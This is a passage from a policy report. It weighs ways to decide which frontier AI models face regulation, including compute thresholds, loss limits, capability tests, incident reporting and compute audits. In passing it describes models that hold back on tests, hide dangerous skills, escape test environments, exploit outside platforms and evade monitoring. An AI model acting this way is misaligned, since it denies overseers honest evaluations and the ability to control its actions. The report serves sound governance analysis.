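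| Official designation | Usually after release | The agency that designates | Nobody notices the model | Only the developers named |
| Incidents | After the event | Victims and investigators | Harm comes first, or the company stays silent | Developers that find and report problems |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | An auditor inside the company | Misses later training, and is easy to worsen on purpose | Leading developers |
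| Share of compute spent on improving AI | Once the company has logged its work | An auditor with the logs | Disputes over what counts | Companies with few customers |
| None (all AI companies) | From the start | Independent testers | Too few testers for too many companies | Everyone |

### The size of the company

The revenue test in the three state laws is a company-based trigger, but it matters only for companies that have also crossed the compute threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes making the company, not the model, the main object of regulation, and suggests spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger.

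A rule triggered by a developer's size can apply to everything the developer does. If California applied SB 53's incident duty to every model from a company with more than $500 million in revenue, it would matter much less that most of the 2026 Claude models took under 10^26 operations. The rule could also cover models that a company uses but has not released, which a duty to publish a report with each release does not. By November 2026 Anthropic had three such models. 机器之心 reports that the best scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

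Revenue is easy to check, because accountants already audit it, but it can lag far behind a company's technical progress. Under the state laws, a company whose revenue rose from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not face the heavier duties until January 2028. Research spending should rise earlier, since AI companies spend heavily before they have many customers, but it is harder to define. A carmaker might spend a lot on AI for its vehicles without training anything like a frontier model, and a legislature would have to decide whether chips bought this year count all at once or over their working life.

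Neither figure would cover a small company that distils a strong model cheaply. A compute threshold would miss it too, so adding a spending test would do little to close the gap.

### Capability tests and the EU's power to designate

The European Commission can treat a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what it must consider, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute used, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission must also consider the model's reach, and must presume a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

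This designation power could cover a model like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which outperforms GPT-4 but is probably below the threshold. But developers below the threshold don't have to notify the Commission, so officials would probably learn about the model when the public did. Counting business users can't help before release either. Because officials assess each model individually, designation burdens few developers needlessly, but it is also slow and easy to neglect.

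A law could instead use test results as the trigger. This would tie the rule more closely to the harm it addresses and treat two equally capable models alike, even if one took ten times as much compute. The drawbacks are timing, cost and reliability. A developer can test a model partway through training, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning may add much of its ability afterwards. Anyone can calculate compute from a company's records, whereas a good test of dangerous skills needs specialists, time and access to the model. If every developer had to run such tests to find out whether the law covered it, small companies would have to pay for them too.

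Tests may also become less reliable as models improve. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that oversight built on benchmarks fails to capture how models "perform for the test". Pachocki expects the next generation of models to be more aware of when people are testing or training them, and the main current methods of auditing their behaviour to degrade further. A low score could then mean that the model lacks a skill, that the testers failed to bring it out, or that the model held back.

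Kaplan argues that to look weak on a general index of capability, a company must either make its product worse, which drives away customers, or lie about the results, which an auditor is more likely to catch. This is a good reason to trust general scores, but a much weaker reason to trust tests of dangerous skills, because few customers pay for a model that can help build a weapon. A developer can train a model to fail such a test at little commercial cost, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether the training removed the skill or only hid it.

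### Incidents

An incident trigger does not require a forecast of what a model can do, and it works however the developer trained it. It would suit events like the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 did not cover. The Governor of California cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

A trigger that waits for an incident also means accepting at least one. The UN drug treaty has this problem because governments can list a chemical only once it is in frequent use, and by then drug makers may have established it as a substitute. For AI, the delay is tolerable if the first incidents are small and someone learns from them, but not if the first serious incident is a catastrophe. The trigger therefore has to cover near misses, such as an agent that gets past a security control but does no damage.

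A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. If each report brought heavy new duties, companies would have a reason to monitor less. It makes more sense for an incident to trigger only a report at first, and for any restrictions to follow from an investigation.

Incident reports would be useful even if they led to no restrictions. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may lock in ineffective rules and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. It treats SB 53 as a way to generate the missing evidence. But if the duty to report depends on a compute threshold, the state will collect evidence only about models it already considers important. INCB's incident system also accepts reports on chemicals that are not under international control, so governments know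 that these make up most of the chemicals reported. Incident reports on models of every size would similarly show how much a compute threshold misses.

### A common limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would also replace compute with another number, but through an agreement among AI companies rather than a law. In Pachocki's view, today's varied AI methods mostly draw on the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, so pretraining loss is a good guide to progress. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.) Companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

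A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute because it needs no estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. If a company finds a way to get the same pretrained model with a third of the operations, its compute total falls but its loss does not. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus, a commentator at METR, who doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but calls it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Loss also doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmarks do, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

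There may not be much time to agree on a limit. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. At the rate of decline that Cotra and Denain measured, 0.156 a year:

time to reach 0.70 = (0.732 − 0.70) / 0.156 ≈ 0.21 years, or about two and a half months

time to reach 0.68 = (0.732 − 0.68) / 0.156 ≈ 0.33 years, or four months

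OpenAI would therefore be in that range from about February 2027, sooner than any legislature is likely to act.

Loss per token is hard to compare between companies because their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200, the one that splits it into 1,200 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token. One that splits it into 1,600 has a loss of 0.75 and looks much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by words or characters instead removes the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment would be easy. The companies would also have to measure loss on the same text.

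Kaplan's objections are harder to fix. Loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A study of open models suggests how large this gap is. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their scores on Epoch AI's index to a simple formula:

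score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly gain among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A limit on loss would therefore leave about half the progress untouched. In one year, models at the limit would improve by nearly the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly to the leading companies. Under a real limit, the gain could be larger because companies would move more effort into training that the limit didn't cover.

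Kaplan also thinks the measure would be easy to manipulate. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer would give up almost nothing by letting it get worse while keeping the finished model just as good. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed its training objective and had a plausible technical reason. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures. Kaplan's argument about incentives seems stronger to the extent that the alternative is a general score that customers care about.

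The last of the three objections is that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning and its error-prone rewards. Anthropic alone runs thousands of training environments, each with a reward that someone has to design well. OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that better pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan concedes there is evidence for this. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can complete more tasks without written reasoning, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors would also improve. Nobody has shown which danger is greater, so basing a binding rule on either view would be rash.

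Companies could also keep inventing better methods under any limit of this kind, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes the concern that they would spend the waiting time doing so. Capability could then jump when the limit ended or if someone stole the methods. Larsen and his colleagues count this among the proposal's main problems but would still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They see a delay as valuable even if some of the lost progress is later made up.

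### Several measures and someone to check them

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each covers something the others miss. For example, a model with unremarkable loss could score highly after reinforcement learning, and a model with an ordinary capability score could be unusually good at evading its monitors.

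Using several measures makes a trigger harder to design, because someone has to decide how to combine them. A rule that applies when a model crosses any one limit will catch more harmless models, while a rule that applies only when a model crosses all of them will miss more dangerous ones. A company that set the limits could choose whichever combination suited its next model.

Kaplan therefore relies on embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees, who could test models the company has not released. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the idea. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows its value and limits. It reports that the evaluators could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had best informed those conclusions, saying that the confidential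 details could help its competitors. METR could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether they mattered. Even with this access, its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

This would be a weak basis for a legal trigger. A court could hardly uphold a duty based on a number if neither the public nor the company's rivals could see the evidence for it, unless the law gave a regulator the right to see all of that evidence.

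### Disclosing how companies divide their compute

On 18 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed measuring all of a company's compute use instead of the total for one model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. The company would publish the share of compute in each category, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In the proposal's illustration, 64% of a company's compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% to serving customers, and 4% to research that does not improve capabilities, such as some safety work.

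The disclosure could support a cap on the capabilities share. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of rapid AI self-improvement) by a year. They expect this delay to be too little on its own and would use the year to set up a more durable system.

The measure would include experiments, data generation and attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, even if no single training run was large. This makes the measure much harder to escape by moving work from one stage of development to another. But deciding which jobs count requires judgement. Larsen and Dean include any job that has some positive effect on capabilities, even safety research with useful side effects, and acknowledge that there is no crisp definition. They also say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

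A cap on the share alone would let large companies use more chips to improve their models than small ones. A company with a million chips could use 150,000 this way and stay within the 15% limit. A rival that used 64,000 of its 100,000 chips, or 64%, would be far over it. A legal version of the cap would need a minimum size, or small research companies with few customers would face the tightest restriction.

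The logs could be useful even without a cap. They would record the chips and hours used to train each model, and an auditor who also knew the arithmetic format and the share of peak speed the chips reached could estimate the model's training compute. This would provide the evidence now missing about models just below a threshold. An audited log would therefore improve a compute threshold as well as offer an alternative to one.

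### California's proposal for every developer

California's November recommendations would apply basic duties to all AI companies, with no trigger. The state would set baseline standards instead of letting each company write its own, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

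Two recently signed laws provide part of the system needed to carry out the recommendations. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. If the legislature adopts the recommendations, developers will no longer be able to avoid the basic standards by training efficiently, earning too little or keeping their compute figures secret.

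Rules for every AI company would cover too many businesses. Under a broad definition, a small business that adapts an open model to book dental appointments is an AI company, and continuous independent testing would cost it far more than the risk could justify. Drug authorities have the same problem with common industrial chemicals, which many businesses handle. Every AI company could reasonably be given a few basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but regulators could not require all of them to test at every stage, at least until there are many more qualified testers. The state would therefore still need some way to decide which models to test first.

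### What to pair with a compute threshold

Compute remains the best way to make the first selection of models to test, because testers can prepare while a model is still in training and developers of small models never have to take part. None of the alternatives offers both advantages. Company spending comes closest, but it doesn't identify which of a company's models to test.

The threshold then needs a broader rule for the cases it misses, and the chemical controls offer two patterns. One is the surveillance list, which EU designation resembles because officials can add a name quickly when they have evidence. INCB's surveillance list roughly tripled the share of reported chemicals that were on an international list, but most were still not on any. Designation would likewise probably catch some models below the threshold but miss many that officials had not yet examined.

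The Chemical Weapons Convention backs up its lists with a purpose-based ban, which automatically covers unlisted chemicals. But no member demanded an inspection of a suspicious site in the treaty's first 25 years. Even a good, broad legal power can go unused if someone has to take the political risk of invoking it.

This evidence favours pairing a compute threshold with company-wide duties. Large developers would report serious incidents and near misses involving any of their models, and would keep audited compute records for all of them. The threshold, perhaps 10^25, would determine which models are tested before release. The duties would begin automatically, without an official having to accuse a company of anything, and most of the cost would fall on companies that already have compliance staff. One useful addition would be a rule modelled on the American surveillance list, under which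 a supplier warned about a customer risks a presumption of recklessness if it keeps selling. A developer warned that its model had caused a specific kind of harm could likewise have to show why continuing to offer it was reasonable.

No government has tried this combination for AI, and the chemical record can't prove that it would work. It would also do little about a small company with a cheaply trained or distilled model. Requiring all developers to report incidents would cover that company, but only after something went wrong. Designation might cover it earlier, but only if officials test models below the threshold often enough to find the dangerous ones.
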